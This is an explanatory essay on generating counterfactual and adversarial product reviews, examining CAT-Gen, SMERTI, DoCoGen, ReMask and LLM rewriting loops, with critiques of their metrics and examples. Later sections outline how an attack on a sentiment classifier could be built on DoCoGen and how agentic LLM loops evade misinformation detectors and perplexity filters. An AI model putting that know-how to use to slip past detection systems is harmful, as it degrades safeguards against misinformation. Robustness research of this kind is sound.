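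They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with variables that had at most ten possible values. A decoder for reviews has to choose from a whole vocabulary at every position, which may explain why Wang and colleagues found training unstable and had to tune the temperature carefully.

The copying loss and the category loss conflict. Minimizing only the copying loss would return the knife review unchanged, and minimizing only the category loss would produce whatever words the classifier scores as most like a phone review, even if they left out the customer's opinion. Wang and colleagues show both losses in their diagram of the model and say that the copying loss keeps the rewrite's meaning similar to the original. They don't say how they weighted the two losses, although the weighting must largely determine how much of the original review the model keeps.

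### Choosing the category that fools the classifier

The victim classifier comes in only at the third stage. CAT-Gen writes the review for every category except its own, runs the sentiment classifier on each version and keeps the one with the highest loss:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a}\left[-\sum_y y \log p(y \mid s_{a'})\right]$$

In this formula, $y$ is 1 for the original review's label and 0 for the other, so the sum reduces to $-\log p$ of the original label. The search therefore picks the rewrite for which the classifier gives that label the lowest probability. If a positive review's CD, pan and phone versions had probabilities of 0.62, 0.41 and 0.18 of being positive, CAT-Gen would choose the phone version. The classifier would also mislabel the pan version, but by a smaller margin.

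Wang and colleagues describe this as a stage of training, but the formula only selects among finished rewrites and doesn't change the decoder's weights. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) instead adds an adversarial loss to the training of the generator, which then writes texts from scratch. CAT-Gen's generator is trained without information about the classifier under attack, so it would produce the same rewrites for any sentiment classifier, and only the choice of category would differ.

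### Nothing in the objective protects the sentiment

None of the three formulas rewards the model for keeping a positive review positive. The copying loss comes closest, but it penalizes replacing "amazing" no more than replacing "edc" if the two words were equally probable. The category loss doesn't depend on sentiment.

The search may make the problem worse by favoring rewrites that change the review's sentiment. If eight rewrites of a positive review are still positive and the ninth has become a complaint, a good sentiment classifier will give the ninth the lowest probability of being positive. CAT-Gen will then select it and count it as a successful attack.

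Hu and colleagues had a partial safeguard that Wang and colleagues do not list among their losses. They noticed that changing one attribute could cause unexpected changes in others, so they fed the generated sentence back into the encoder and required it to recover the original summary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Attr},z} = -\mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(c)}\left[\log q_E(z \mid \tilde{G}_\tau(z, c))\right]$$

Here $\tilde{G}_\tau(z,c)$ is the generated sentence in its soft form and $q_E$ is the encoder's distribution over summaries. A version of this for reviews would penalise a rewrite for losing the customer's opinion if $z$ contained it, and also for dropping the mention of the knife if $z$ contained that.

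A second classifier could directly train the decoder to preserve sentiment. Hu and colleagues give each attribute its own discriminator, which can learn from its own labelled data, and the discriminators can be used in any combination. This could weaken an attack, though, because if the second classifier made the same mistakes as the victim, it would train the decoder to avoid the rewrites that fool the victim.

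Wang and colleagues rely instead on the category classifier's data, which they balanced by sentiment. Without this step, if phones attracted more complaints than books, the classifier could learn to treat complaints as a sign of a phone review, and the decoder would learn to add complaints to phone reviews. Balancing removes this overall link between category and sentiment, but not the links between particular products and particular words of praise. People call games "fun" much more often than saucepans. In one published example, a game that is "so much fun" becomes a CD that is "so much better", and the version about a pan also loses "fun".

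Several of the same researchers later met a similar problem in detecting abusive comments. In *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (2021), Balashankar, Wang and colleagues point out that a comment's target can be correlated with its intent. Some groups receive more direct attacks, while comments about others are more often descriptive, so swapping the name of the group leaves this imbalance in place. The researchers therefore used sentence templates to vary the group and the intent separately. Templates produce much less varied text than CAT-Gen, but researchers know what has changed in each sentence.

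By 2023, six of CAT-Gen's eight authors had stopped assuming that a rewrite keeps the original review's label. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) say that this assumption "does not always hold", as when "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great". They train a further classifier on a small number of human-labelled examples to predict a rewrite's label from the original text, its label and the rewrite. In their tests, adding rewrites with assumed labels to the training data raised the error rate on Amazon clothing reviews from 20.0% to 21.5%, while their best method for predicting the labels lowered it to 12.9%. The rewrites were film reviews changed by edits such as insertions and deletions, rather than by switching the product, so these figures don't measure how often CAT-Gen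 itself gets a label wrong.

Newer generators are designed to control several attributes at once. *C3TG* (2025) pairs a large language model with classifiers for up to 17 attributes and uses their scores to adjust the probability of each next word. It then revises the text repeatedly, penalising conflicts between attributes. It is meant for controlled writing in general, but the same approach could be used to change a review's subject while penalising any change of sentiment.

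### The training data

The ten Amazon categories include electronics, kitchen goods, games and books. Wang and colleagues trained the category classifier on 60,000 reviews from each category (600,000 in total), separate from the 160,000 used to train the sentiment classifier. They kept another 10,000 reviews for tuning and 10,000 for the final test.

A practical advantage of CAT-Gen is that the reviews used to train it on product categories can be different from those used to train the victim classifier on sentiment. The method could therefore also work with any other attribute for which labelled texts exist. Wang and colleagues suggest writing style, or demographic attributes for tests of fairness.

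The knife review has 21 words and two commas, close to the limit of 25 tokens. Short reviews are easier to compress into one summary and reconstruct, but changing a single word is also more likely to change how they are classified, since each word is a larger part of the evidence. These experiments don't show whether the method would work on a review of several paragraphs.

### From knife to phone case, word by word

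The phone-case review has the same number of words as the knife review, and only four of them differ:

| Position | Knife review | Phone-case review | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | knife | case | Names the new product |
| 6 | edc | iphone5 | Gives the product a new use |
| 12 | switched | problem | Turns a neutral remark into the start of a complaint |
| 21 | knife | kindle | Names a different product again |

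The rewrite begins well. It keeps "amazing" and replaces "knife" with "case", which is a good substitute, and an iPhone 5 is a sensible thing to use a case for. The only flaw in this part is a full stop in place of the comma after the product's name. The decoder then copied the next few words, about using it for a long time, which would suit almost any product.

The model made a mistake at the twelfth word, where it replaced "switched" with "problem". The change of category didn't require a replacement, since a customer can also switch phone cases. The most likely explanation is that "only problem" is a very common phrase in reviews, so the decoder produced "problem" after "only". It then went back to copying the original with "because", which no longer fits. The original review gave a harmless reason for changing knives, but the rewrite seems to describe a problem without making clear what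 it is.

The last word, "kindle", shows another limit of writing one word at a time. A careful editor would have changed both mentions of the knife to "case", but CAT-Gen has no rule that connects them. A Kindle is an e-reader, and the category classifier may well treat it as good evidence for phones and accessories, so "kindle" would satisfy the category loss just as "case" does.

Wang and colleagues do not report a test of which of these changes fooled the sentiment classifier. A researcher could easily find out by running the classifier on all 16 combinations of the four replacements. If adding "problem" alone made the classifier label the knife review negative, the result would have little to do with the product category.

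The paper's other examples have similar problems. CAT-Gen turned a negative book review into a kitchen review by changing "lacking in good directions" to "covered in good directions", which removes a complaint. The classifier labelled the new review positive. CAT-Gen also turned a positive review in the movie category, which began "good fluffy, southern mystery", into a clothing review beginning "good fabric, no thin". It changed "not as predictable as some", which is praise for a mystery, to "not as predictable as pictured", which sounds like a complaint that the clothes did not match the photograph. The clothing review still ends with a promise to "read the rest of the series".

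In their 2021 survey of robustness, Wang and colleagues class CAT-Gen as a sentence-level method, together with programs that rephrase whole sentences. The decoder can restructure a sentence, but in the printed examples it replaces words in place, and every rewrite has as many words as its original.

Readers might disagree about whether these rewrites keep their labels. Wang and colleagues published CAT-Gen at EMNLP in November 2020, and neither the published paper nor the preprint includes a human evaluation, which could have settled how often they do. The two versions give the same results and differ only in minor wording. For example, the attributes are "label-irrelevant by definition" in the preprint and "label-invariant by definition" in the published paper. In a separate abstract on Google's research website, Wang and colleagues promise "better task-label invariance guarantees" than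 many existing methods offer. That promise does not appear in the published paper, which has no experiment that would support it.

### How far accuracy falls

The sentiment classifier labelled 91.9% of the original test reviews correctly. Its accuracy on rewritten reviews falls steadily as CAT-Gen searches more categories, as expected when an attacker gets more attempts. Wang and colleagues plot this decline on a scale from 90% down to 78%. If the curve ends near 78%, the classifier still gives nearly four in five reviews their original label after the search has picked the rewrite of each that it handles worst.

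CAT-Gen is a weak attack compared with TextFooler, which made a similar network misclassify nearly all news items. Wang and colleagues add that they can reduce accuracy to almost zero "with filtering", but the filter keeps only the rewrites that the classifier misclassified, so low accuracy is guaranteed.

The modest fall in accuracy implies that the classifier's errors are concentrated in rewrites of the same reviews. If it were wrong on 8.1% of rewrites, the same as its error rate on original reviews, and its errors were independent, it would be right on all nine rewrites of a review only about 47% of the time. The actual accuracy is near 78%. The classifier seems to get some reviews wrong in almost any category and most reviews right in all of them. Results for each category would help to explain this, but Wang and colleagues don't report which categories the search chose most often.

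### Variety and fluency

Wang and colleagues measured variety by comparing successful attacks with the original reviews with BLEU-4, where a lower score means less shared wording. They measured fluency using perplexity under three language models. They also applied both measures to TextFooler and to NL-adv, another attack that replaces words with near-synonyms.

| | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
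|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 against the original | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
| Perplexity, model trained on Google Billion Words | 1853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WikiText-103 | 1805.4 | 1188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WMT news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |

CAT-Gen changes more of the wording than the other two, and the printed examples understate how much. Ignoring punctuation, the examples have BLEU-4 scores between about 54 and 62, well above CAT-Gen's average of 38.8, so a typical rewrite differs from its original much more than the phone-case review does. A low score doesn't show that the changes were the right ones, because a model that ignored the input and wrote about something else would score even lower.

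The evidence that CAT-Gen's texts are more fluent is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their perplexity is lower by a wide margin under two language models. Under the third, trained on news, TextFooler has the lowest perplexity and CAT-Gen's is about 7% higher. Changing only the language model moves TextFooler from last place to first, which is a reason not to put much weight on any of the three rankings.

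Without the perplexity of the unaltered reviews, it is also unclear whether 729.5 is close to normal for an Amazon review. Customers write in fragments, leave out capitals and use abbreviations such as "edc", so a language model trained on news or encyclopedia articles may assign high perplexity even to a genuine review. Perplexity is also an average over words, so a text can score well despite one badly wrong word, such as "kindle".

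### Transfer to other classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples from CAT-Gen and other attacks also fool other models. From each attack, they collected 1,000 texts that the original convolutional network misclassified. They then tested these texts on a retrained version of the network and on an LSTM, which has a different design.

| Accuracy on 1,000 successful attacks | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
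|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained convolutional network | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| LSTM | 85.6% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

Lower accuracy in this table means stronger transfer. The retrained network classifies 84.7% of TextFooler's examples correctly, so only 15.3% still fool it, compared with 50.7% of CAT-Gen's. The paper describes CAT-Gen's result as the "lowest attack success rate", but its success rate is the highest of the three.

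With 1,000 examples, the sampling error is about three points either way, so chance does not explain the gap of more than 30 points. CAT-Gen's results for the retrained network and the LSTM are too close to tell apart, so the classifier's design evidently matters little here. The difficulty likely comes from the training data or the texts themselves.

Part of the gap probably exists because TextFooler searches more than CAT-Gen does. TextFooler's many queries tend to find weaknesses peculiar to one network, and these often disappear with retraining. CAT-Gen has only nine texts to choose from, so its successes are less likely to depend on such weaknesses.

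Another possibility is that some of the rewrites changed the review's sentiment, in which case even a good classifier would be marked wrong on them. Accuracies of 49.3% and 51.5% are close to chance, which could also happen if many of the texts no longer had a clear sentiment.

The percentages also don't show how many reviews each attack originally fooled. If CAT-Gen lowers accuracy from 91.9% to about 78%, it succeeds on roughly 14 reviews in 100, and about 7 of those still fool the retrained classifier. Wang and colleagues don't give TextFooler's success rate on their reviews. If it was around 90 in 100, as it was for the convolutional network on news items, about 14 would still fool the retrained classifier. TextFooler might therefore produce more transferable attacks from the same set of reviews, even though each of its successes is much less likely to transfer.

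Examples that still fool a classifier after retraining are more useful for improving it, since retraining alone does not get rid of them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) accordingly lists CAT-Gen among methods for producing extra training data. Wang and colleagues used their rewrites this way, with large gains on further rewrites from the same model.

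## Masking the topic words of a longer passage and filling them in again

CAT-Gen rewrites the whole review from one compressed summary, including the words unrelated to the product. A program can instead blank out only the words that belong to the old product and fill the gaps with words that suit the new one. Preserving the customer's opinion then depends mainly on the words left in place, so it matters which words the program blanks out.

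### SMERTI

In *Keep Calm and Switch On!*, Feng, Li and Hoey (2019) took this approach with SMERTI, a program meant to change what a text is about while preserving its sentiment and fluency. One use they had in mind was correcting chatbot replies that have the right emotional tone but the wrong subject.

The user gives SMERTI a text and a new topic word. In one example, the text is "i love this hotel! the beds are comfortable and the service is great!" and the new word is "restaurant". SMERTI's three modules replace the old topic word, mask the words related to it, and fill in the gaps.

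The replacement module has to find the word that "restaurant" should replace. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, lists the nouns and noun phrases in the text. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, turns each of them into a vector, and SMERTI compares these with the vector for "restaurant":

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

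Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.5. "Hotel" has the highest score, so the method replaces it, and the text now begins "i love this restaurant!" but still includes praise for the beds.

The masking module blanks out other words that are similar to "hotel", the old topic word, because words such as "beds" no longer fit the new topic. It then merges neighbouring blanks into one, which the next module can fill with a phrase of any length. The user sets a limit on the masking rate, the share of words blanked out. SMERTI starts with a low similarity threshold and raises it in steps of 0.05 until the masking rate is within the limit.

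| Limit on masking | Text after masking | Words of praise left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | i love this restaurant! [blank] are comfortable and the [blank] is great! | love, comfortable, great |
| 40% | i love this restaurant! [blank] are [blank] and [blank] is great! | love, great |
| 60% | [blank] this restaurant! [blank] are [blank] and [blank] is great! | great |
| 80% | [blank] restaurant! [blank] and [blank] great! | great |

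The infilling module is a neural network that writes the missing words. Feng and colleagues tried a recurrent network and a transformer, the same type of network as BERT. They hid 15%, 30% or 45% of the words in real texts at random and trained the network to restore them. This training doesn't require pairs of hotel and restaurant reviews.

In another example, the original review praises a restaurant's "great food, large portions" and a family breakfast, and the new topic is pizza. With a 20% limit, the transformer version of SMERTI produced "great pizza, large slices" and changed the breakfast to lunch. With an 80% limit, it produced "great pizza, chewy crust! nice ambiance and i really enjoyed it", which leaves out the family.

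Feng and colleagues compared SMERTI with a program that changes each word separately by subtracting the old topic's vector from the word's vector, adding the new topic's, and looking up the word nearest the result. In the breakfast review, this program replaced "and" with "dough" and "really" with "crust", producing "my family dough i crust enjoyed our saturday morning breakfast". Both new words relate to pizza, but neither fits the sentence. SMERTI's network is less likely to produce such a mismatch because it fills each gap using the words around it.

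Feng and colleagues' poster for *Keep Calm and Switch On!* has a neater example, in which a complaint about sunshine and sunscreen becomes one about rain and umbrellas. The finished text is identical to the desired result given on the poster, so it is probably an illustration of the method and not SMERTI's actual output.

None of the three modules measures sentiment. In the hotel review, SMERTI removes "comfortable" before any other word of praise, presumably because people so often use it about hotels. The replacement module can also reverse the opinion by itself. When the new word was "amazing", SMERTI substituted it for "terrible" in a complaint about customer service. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by choosing new verbs and adjectives that were not on a list of sentiment words. Masking could still remove sentiment words, however, and the sentiment survived less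 often as the masking rate rose.

### The definition of a domain counterfactual

Three years later, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, applied masking to reviews of several sentences. DoCoGen stands for domain counterfactual generation. A domain counterfactual is a version of a text moved to another domain, such as another product category, with everything else kept as it was. For a review $x$ with label $y$ and a new domain $\mathcal{D}'$, Calderon and colleagues want a text $x'$ such that

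$$x' \sim P_{\mathcal{D}'}(X \mid Y = y) \quad \text{and} \quad x' \simeq_{\mathcal{D}'} x.$$

The condition on the left requires $x'$ to be a plausible review from the new domain with the same label as the original. The condition on the right requires it to be the counterpart of $x$, so the program can't return any negative review of an electronic device. Calderon and colleagues give this relation a symbol but no formula, which would be hard to write because nobody can say exactly what a customer who liked a film's pacing would have liked about a flight. In practice, the algorithm determines what counts as a counterpart.

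They built DoCoGen to help train classifiers when labelled data is scarce. In their experiments a sentiment classifier had only 100 labelled reviews, all from one category. DoCoGen rewrote those reviews for other categories and kept the labels, and training on the larger set did improve accuracy. The whole program is

$$\text{DoCoGen}(x, \mathcal{D}') = G(M(x), v')$$

where $M(x)$ is the review with its topic words blanked out, $v'$ is a vector that represents the new domain, and $G$ is the model that fills the gaps.

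### Scoring the words

DoCoGen decides what to blank out by counting how many reviews in each category contain a word. From these counts it estimates $P(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, the probability that a review containing the word $w$ comes from domain $\mathcal{D}$, treating all domains as equally likely beforehand. The word's affinity to the domain is

$$\rho(w, \mathcal{D}) = P(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\left(1 - \frac{H(D \mid w)}{\log N}\right)$$

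where $N$ is the number of domains and $H(D \mid w)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the word is spread over them. The entropy is 0 if the word occurs in only one domain and $\log N$ if it is equally common in all of them. A word therefore has a high affinity to a domain if it occurs mostly there and not in many other places.

The masking score is the affinity to the old domain minus the affinity to the new one:

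$$m(w, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}') = \rho(w, \mathcal{D}) - \rho(w, \mathcal{D}')$$

DoCoGen blanks out a word if its score is above 0.08.

Suppose there are four domains with 1,000 reviews each, and "knife" occurs in 50 kitchen reviews and in 1 review from each of the others. (These counts are invented.) The probability that a review containing "knife" is a kitchen review is $50/53 \approx 0.943$, and for each other domain it is $1/53 \approx 0.019$. The entropy is about 0.280, and $\log 4$ is about 1.386, so the term in brackets is $1 - 0.280/1.386 \approx 0.798$. The affinity of "knife" is then about 0.753 to kitchen goods and 0.015 to electronics. For a move from kitchen to electronics,

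$$m \approx 0.753 - 0.015 \approx 0.74,$$

which is far above the threshold. If "excellent" occurs in 40 reviews from every domain, its entropy is exactly $\log 4$. The term in brackets is 0, so the word has no affinity to any domain and a masking score of 0.

The same formula gives these results for two more words with invented counts:

| Word | Reviews per 1,000: kitchen, electronics, DVD, airline | Move | Score | Result |
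|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 50, 1, 1, 1 | kitchen to electronics | 0.74 | blanked out |
| excellent | 40, 40, 40, 40 | any | 0 | kept |
| plug | 30, 30, 1, 1 | kitchen to electronics | 0 | kept |
| plug | 30, 30, 1, 1 | kitchen to DVD | 0.19 | blanked out |
| well-paced | 1, 1, 20, 1 | DVD to airline | 0.51 | blanked out |

DoCoGen subtracts a word's affinity to the new domain because some words fit both domains. "Plug", for example, is typical of kitchen goods but can stay in a review of an electronic device.

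A threshold of 0.08 is quite low. With four domains, a word passes it once it is a little over four times as common in the old domain as in each of the other three. Calderon and colleagues chose this value for changing the topic, because it moved more than 80% of the texts to the new domain, so it may not be the best value for keeping the sentiment.

The program also scores pairs and triples of words. It blanks out single words first, then any high-scoring pair that doesn't contain a blanked word, then triples. When it turns an airline review into a kitchen review, it removes "entertainment" from "entertainment system" but keeps "system", which has a low score by itself.

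To make the estimates less sensitive to small counts, DoCoGen adds 1 to each count for single words, 5 for pairs and 7 for triples. This would lower the score of "knife" from 0.74 to about 0.58. The code in nitaytech's *DoCoGen* repository on GitHub gives a score of zero to any term that occurs fewer than 10 times. This probably explains why one published example keeps a name from the original review, which praises two makers of a television show, Denis Leary and Peter Tolan. The airline version reads "Tolan managed to improve on an already amazing flight", and the kitchen version refers to "chef Tolan".

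DoCoGen masks more of a review when the original and target categories are less alike. It masked 19.7% of the text when moving electronics reviews to kitchen goods, but 38.0% when moving airline reviews to kitchen goods. Calderon and colleagues report an average of 25.2%, which includes reviews masked for their own category. Without those, the average is 28.3%.

### Filling the gaps

DoCoGen fills the gaps with T5, a language model from Google that takes one text as input and outputs another. T5 turns each word or piece of a word into a vector before processing it. DoCoGen adds an extra vector, the orientation vector, before these to indicate which category the new text should belong to.

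Each category has four orientation vectors, which start as T5's vectors for the category's name and three of its typical words. For kitchen goods the words are "kitchen", "dishwasher", "pan" and "oven", and for electronics "electronics", "ipod", "router" and "software". Training then adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the model. Using a different vector for the same category gives a different rewrite. For example, a review that called an airline's announcements "very clear understandable" became praise for the actors with the "actor" vector and for the plots with the "plot" vector.

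To train the model, Calderon and colleagues take a real review, blank out its topic words, add an orientation vector for the review's own category, and have the model reproduce the original. The training data consists of about 104,000 reviews in four categories, without sentiment labels or matched pairs of reviews. If the old and new categories are the same, every masking score is zero, so the program picks another category at random for the scoring. It also blanks out a further 5% to add variety.

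This training avoids a weakness of CAT-Gen, whose decoder could copy a review while making little use of the category. DoCoGen removes a word such as "knife" before the model receives the review, so the model has to restore it from the orientation vector and any clues in the remaining words. The training also resembles the final task more closely than SMERTI's does. SMERTI's network is trained on random gaps, many of them left by ordinary words such as "the", but then has to fill gaps left by topic words.

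To rewrite a kitchen review for electronics, DoCoGen blanks out the kitchen words and replaces the kitchen vector with an electronics one. The model may write only words from the original review and words that score high enough for the new category compared with at least one other category. Taken literally, this rule means that a word used about equally across categories, such as "excellent", can fill a gap only if the original review contained it. If DoCoGen blanks out a word of praise, the replacement will usually have to come from the new category's vocabulary.

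Calderon and colleagues then filter out the worst rewrites. They train a classifier to recognise the category of real reviews and discard any rewrite that it doesn't assign to the intended category. They also discard rewrites that have fewer than four words or share less than 25% of their words with the original. The filter doesn't check sentiment, so it would let through a fluent electronics review that had turned a complaint into praise.

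### A knife, a mouse and a delayed flight

One of Calderon and colleagues' examples is another knife review, a negative one of 40 words. The customer calls it "a good knife" but complains that "Quality Control was poor" and that the blade arrived slightly bent. DoCoGen's version for electronics is about an iPod. It keeps the complaint about quality control but changes the bent blade to a "slightly flimsy" iPod and "solid" to "very easy to use". The rewrite is still a complaint about a new product that should have been in better condition, and most of the text around the new words is the customer's own.

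DoCoGen turned a longer review, which begins "disappointed with the mouse", into a review of a workout DVD. The original complains that a computer mouse is hard to control and uses up its batteries too quickly. DoCoGen changed every mention of the mouse to "the workout", whereas CAT-Gen changed one "knife" to "case" and the other to "kindle". The customer who used the mouse for about six hours a week and expected "a lot more battery life" became a reviewer who does the workout six days a week and "should be getting a lot more exercise in my life". The masking left "disappointed", "two serious problems" and "difficult" in place, so the new review was almost certain to be negative.

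The process also worked when it removed much more of the text. An airline passenger complained about a fuel strike that delayed a flight for over four hours. After masking, the start of the complaint read "One major problem was that the day I", followed by four gaps with only a few words between them. When DoCoGen filled the gaps, the text was still a complaint, though an odd one, about a labour strike that left the customer "without a coffee maker for the night".

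### Praise and complaints that belong to one category

The method is less reliable when the words it removes carry the sentiment. A DVD review in the same set of examples calls a film's direction "excellent" and describes "a well-paced and interesting story". In the airline version, the service is "excellent" and the story becomes "a well-groomed and professional crew". The method kept "excellent" because people use it about everything, but replaced "well-paced" because people say it about films and hardly ever about flights.

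Calderon and colleagues consider this an advantage. They want a classifier to rely on pivots, words that are common in several domains and useful for the task, such as "excellent". If a training set contains the film review and its airline version with the same label, "excellent" appears in both and "well-paced" in only one, so the classifier should learn to give more weight to "excellent". This works as long as the new words are also positive. The masking score can't ensure that, because it depends only on how often a word occurs in each category, and so DoCoGen treats "well-paced" as a film word, just like "actor".

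In an example from the paper's appendix, the film, electronics and kitchen versions of an airline review all turn a complaint into praise. The passenger found the seat "uncomfortable", a word that presumably has a strong link to airlines. The corresponding sentence in the film version ends with "was well done". In the electronics version a microphone "was very nice", and in the kitchen version cleaning up "was easy". The original review was mixed and also praised the entertainment system, so one changed sentence may not be enough to change its overall sentiment, but it easily could be in a short review.

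Hong, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *ReMask*, tried to improve the masking. They object that DoCoGen's word counts ignore context and are unreliable for uncommon words. For example, DoCoGen leaves "tearjerker" in place, although it plainly suggests a film. ReMask starts with DoCoGen's masks, then masks any other words that strongly influence the decision of a classifier trained to recognise categories, according to the classifier's internal weights. This removes too much, so the program restores words one at a time, starting with those that reveal least about the old category. It stops before the classifier's probability for that category reaches 0.4.

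One DVD review ends "Very satisfying!" ReMask's extra masking removed "satisfying", and the restoring step put it back. The finished review, now about earphones, kept the customer's verdict but also contained the sentence "I loved green color in the earphone". In another example, a customer calls a Sony remote control "poorly designed" and says that a different remote "works perfectly". DoCoGen masked "designed" and "works perfectly", while ReMask kept both. ReMask therefore preserved more of the review, but "works perfectly" praises a rival product, so the review would probably have been just as negative without it.

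Neither program removes every trace of the old category. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the original category from the blanked text. With 400 training examples, it was right 40.6% of the time on DoCoGen's texts and 15.4% on ReMask's. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 86.6% and 85.2%. The remaining words, or perhaps the pattern of gaps, still contained a lot of information about the original product. A finished rewrite is therefore likely to mix the two categories, even if a reader would notice only the new one.

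### How long the texts are

The programs that change a text's subject differ a great deal in how much text they can handle:

| Program | Length of text | Built to |
|---|---|---|
| SMERTI | Under 20 words | Adapt chatbot replies and produce extra training data |
| CAT-Gen | At most 25 tokens | Attack classifiers |
| DoCoGen | Up to 96 tokens, usually several sentences | Produce training data for new categories |

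Feng and colleagues left out longer texts because they found that many "ramble on". T5's tokens, unlike CAT-Gen's, can be pieces of words, so 96 tokens make somewhat fewer than 96 words. The mouse review has 77 words, nearly four times as many as the knife review that CAT-Gen rewrote.

Only DoCoGen and ReMask, which use the same limit, handle passages as long as a paragraph, and DoCoGen is meant to help classifiers rather than fool them. The attack by Waghela and colleagues is meant for whole documents, but it does not change their subject.

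Masking probably handles long passages better because DoCoGen, unlike CAT-Gen, doesn't have to compress the text. T5 can attend to each unmasked word as it generates, and about 70% of the review remains to copy.

Even DoCoGen shortens many reviews. It keeps only the first 96 tokens, and the median labelled review in Calderon and colleagues' data has 89 words, so it may cut the end off about half of them. This could matter for sentiment, since customers often give their verdict in the last sentence. For example, a review that lists three faults but concludes that the product is wonderful would lose its conclusion before the rewriting began.

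### What an attack built on DoCoGen would need

The main thing missing is a victim. DoCoGen writes its reviews without consulting any sentiment classifier, and Calderon and colleagues use all the acceptable ones as training data. An attacker would add the search that CAT-Gen performs in its final stage, extended to cover the orientation vectors as well as the categories:

$$(\mathcal{D}^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}' \neq \mathcal{D},\; v'} \left[-\log p\big(y \mid G(M(x), v')\big)\right]$$

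Here $p$ is the victim's probability for the original label $y$, and $v'$ is one of the four orientation vectors for the new category. With three other categories, the attacker would have 12 candidates for each review, compared with nine for CAT-Gen. The candidates are easy to obtain because nitaytech's code has an option that produces a rewrite for every orientation vector.

T5 uses a beam search, which keeps the four most probable versions of the text as it writes and normally returns only the best. If more candidates are needed, returning all four would raise the number from 12 to 48. The code can control attributes other than the product category if the data contains labels for them.

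The attack would also need a way to preserve the sentiment, because its search, like CAT-Gen's, would tend to pick rewrites that had turned a word like "uncomfortable" into "well done". An attacker could stop DoCoGen from masking words on a sentiment list, such as the one Feng and colleagues used to choose their topic words. This would keep "uncomfortable", but it would also keep "well-paced" if that were on the list, and the model would then have to write an airline review around it. The list might also miss words such as "bent", which is a complaint about a blade but not about a drinking straw. It would be safer to have a person check at least the rewrites that fool the classifier.

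If DoCoGen shortens a review to 96 tokens, the attacker should compare the victim's prediction on the new review with its prediction on the shortened original. Otherwise, a changed prediction might be due to the missing ending.

DoCoGen also offers a control that CAT-Gen lacks. Calderon and colleagues produce 16 versions of each review, four for every category including its own. A kitchen review therefore has four rewrites that are still about kitchen goods, made by the same masking and filling. If a classifier's prediction changed as often on these as on the electronics versions, the cause would be the rewriting rather than the new category. Without this comparison, a successful attack would leave the same doubt as the phone-case review.

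## Rewriting passages with large language models

CAT-Gen and DoCoGen needed training on large collections of reviews before they could rewrite one. A large language model can change a text's topic in response to a written request. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) gives a prompt for this, with a worked example that begins with the sentence "The athlete set a new record in the marathon". The example replaces the words that make the sentence about sport with "patient", "showed improvement" and "rehabilitation", which makes it about health. The prompt also instructs the model to avoid unnecessary changes.

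In that study the correct label is the topic, so a classifier should change its prediction when the topic changes. A prompt for product reviews would name the new product and add that the customer's opinion must stay the same. The athlete example suggests that this instruction would matter, because the new sentence, about showing improvement, is less enthusiastic than the old one, about setting a record.

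Length is no longer much of a limit. Even DoCoGen was limited to 96 tokens, but in *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write texts averaging more than 300 words. Fluency has also improved. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish a language model's product reviews from real ones.

A fluent rewrite can still make unrequested changes that are harder to spot than CAT-Gen's stray "kindle". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essay revisions made by people with those made by language models. The models increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%, while people typically changed any category of emotion by less than 5%. If the same happened to a review, it would probably keep its label but express the sentiment more strongly, and a classifier might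 find it easier to label than the original.

*RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score texts, checks for side effects of rewriting by having the language model change an attribute and then change it back. A knife review would be rewritten as a phone-case review and then back into a knife review. If a classifier labeled the final version differently from the customer's own text, the change of product could not be the reason, because both texts are about a knife.

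### The rewriting loop

Most attacks of this kind repeat a few steps. The attacker asks a language model for a rewrite, submits it to the victim classifier and reads the output. A second model, or the same one with another prompt, checks whether the rewrite has kept the original's meaning or label. If the victim got the text right, or the rewrite failed the check, the attacker adds that result to the prompt and asks for another version. The attack on a text $x$ with label $y$ succeeds if, for some attempt $t$ up to the limit $T$,

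$$f(x_t) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x, x_t) \geq \sigma,$$

where $x_t$ is the rewrite, $s$ is the checking model's score and $\sigma$ is the pass mark.

This loop usually needs far fewer queries than TextFooler's search, because the language model can use information about the task and its earlier failed attempts. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) tested three versions of such a loop on four misinformation detection systems, with up to 10 attempts per text. The version that kept the full history of attempts in the prompt succeeded most often, and its advantage was largest against the systems that were hardest to fool.

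A classifier can look more robust than it is if the attack tries too few rewrites. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Their search tried 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, and they found that smaller searches could make a model seem misleadingly robust.

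Perplexity filters, which reject odd-sounding text, are no longer much use against rewrites by large language models. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting*, the original texts had a perplexity of 207 and the successful rewrites had between 73 and 111, so a filter would be more likely to reject the originals. The rewrites were also harder to read, at about college level, compared with about eighth-grade level for the originals.

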